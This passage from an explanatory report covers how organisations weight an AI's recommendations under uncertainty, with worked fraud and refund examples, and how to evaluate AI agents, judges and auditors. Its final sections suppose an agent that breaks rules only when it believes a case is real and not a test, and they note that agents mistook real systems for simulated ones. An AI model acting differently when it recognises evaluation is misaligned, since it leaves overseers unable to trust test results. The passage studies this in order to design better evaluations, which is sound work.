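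*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* develops a more elaborate rule for conditions that can change. The organisation sets the AI's authority using the information available at the time, including beliefs about hidden conditions, a measure of risk, the recommendation of an established process, and the AI's own recommendation, stated confidence and past reliability.

In an illustration, the retailer may be facing either ordinary claims or a wave of fraud. Yesterday it put the chance of a fraud wave at 20%, and either condition has a 90% chance of lasting another day. Before looking at today's claims, the retailer should therefore put the chance at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The AI's reading of today's claims points to fraud with a probability of 70%. The update multiplies the two sources of evidence and rescales the result:

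(0.26 × 0.70)/(0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.30) = 0.45

The rule then calculates Belief-at-Risk as *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*, where *H* is how uncertain the organisation is, *D* is how far its beliefs have just moved and *C* is the expected loss. If the loss is 1 in a fraud wave and 0 otherwise, and beliefs were stable yesterday, Belief-at-Risk rises from 0.14 to 0.52. But if the retailer becomes certain that there is a fraud wave, *H* and therefore Belief-at-Risk fall to zero, even though the expected loss is at its highest. A separate penalty for operational risk has to cover that case.

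The decision rule gives the AI's recommendation a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and the established process gets the rest. It chooses the weight with the greatest expected benefit after penalties for operational risk, Belief-at-Risk, departing from the established process and intervening. It also considers how today's choice affects later decisions. In a simplified version, the organisation maximises *αG* − *λα* × Belief-at-Risk − *kα*², where *G* is the expected gain from following the AI, and *λ* and *k* set the size of two penalties. The best weight is:

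*α* = (*G* − *λ* × Belief-at-Risk)/(2*k*)

With *G* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, the AI's weight falls from 0.57 to 0.10 as the risk rises. If the AI proposes a refund of £300 and the established process gives £200, the payment, their weighted average, falls from £257 to £210. Averaging makes sense for amounts but not for decisions to approve or refuse, where the retailer could instead use the weight to set the agent's payment limit.

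In this system, an AI that merely claims more confidence gains no authority if its evidence, recommendations and record stay the same. Validation used simulated investment markets and a replay of historical data. The table shows average annual growth over 500 simulations of each kind of AI:

| Simulated AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Adaptive authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
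| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Excellent | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule prevents most of the damage from a failing AI, but captures only about a third of the extra growth that an excellent one offers. If the AI is always poor, the established process alone does better than the rule.

A second set of simulations compared the adaptive rule with five simpler ones. The adaptive rule scored highest with fragile, improving and high-quality AI. When the AI was persistently poor, it scored slightly lower than a rule that pulls decisions towards the established process. The score closely resembled the objective that the adaptive rule maximises, which probably helped it. On investment return relative to risk, its average rank was no better than a simple threshold on the AI's stated confidence. A company should therefore test a simple rule first.

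### Errors that a larger test may not remove

Adding tasks to an evaluation reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally distinguishes variation between test items and repeated runs, which averages out, from the effect of choosing a particular model or scoring method, which remains.

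Such a bias can reverse a comparison. In the factorial example, the strong model was right 80% of the time alone and 78% with a reviewer. Suppose an AI judge normally accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but accepts 40% of wrong answers when a reviewer has polished the wording. The judge would then score the model at 80% alone and 83% with a reviewer, so a 2-point loss would look like a 3-point gain.

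Evaluators should use a payment record or a test instead of a judge when either can settle the question. Otherwise, people who do not know which arrangement produced each answer should label a sample of the answers, and the evaluator should report how the result changes with different judges. AI auditors need similar checks. Ma and colleagues gave several models the same 100 records, 44 of which contained a planted failure. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged all 44, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged 18. When Sol had to follow a strict format for evidence, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a program could locate, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote freely. A cited step may exist but still fail to support the finding, so someone has to read it.

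A test of ordinary size will probably contain no rare, severe failures. Showing with 95% confidence that their rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Testing the safeguard directly is often more practical, for example by sending 1,000 forbidden payments to a copy of the payment system. The chance of a severe failure is the chance that the agent attempts one multiplied by the chance that the safeguard then misses it. The direct test estimates the chance of a miss, and this estimate is reliable only if the artificial attempts resemble real ones.

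An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of tempting cases it believes are real, but never in those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 60% of tests. The evaluator would measure a violation rate of 2%, and running more of the same tests would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. Recognition can also distort a comparison between arrangements if one makes the test easier to spot.

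The evaluator can build tests from real cases, mix them with ordinary work and compare the results with records from actual use. If the agent behaves worse in real work than in matched tests, the test results do not reliably predict its behaviour. Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as in the security tests where Claude models had been told that real systems were simulated. Tests of harmful actions therefore need an environment with no connection to real systems, even if this makes them easier to recognise as tests.
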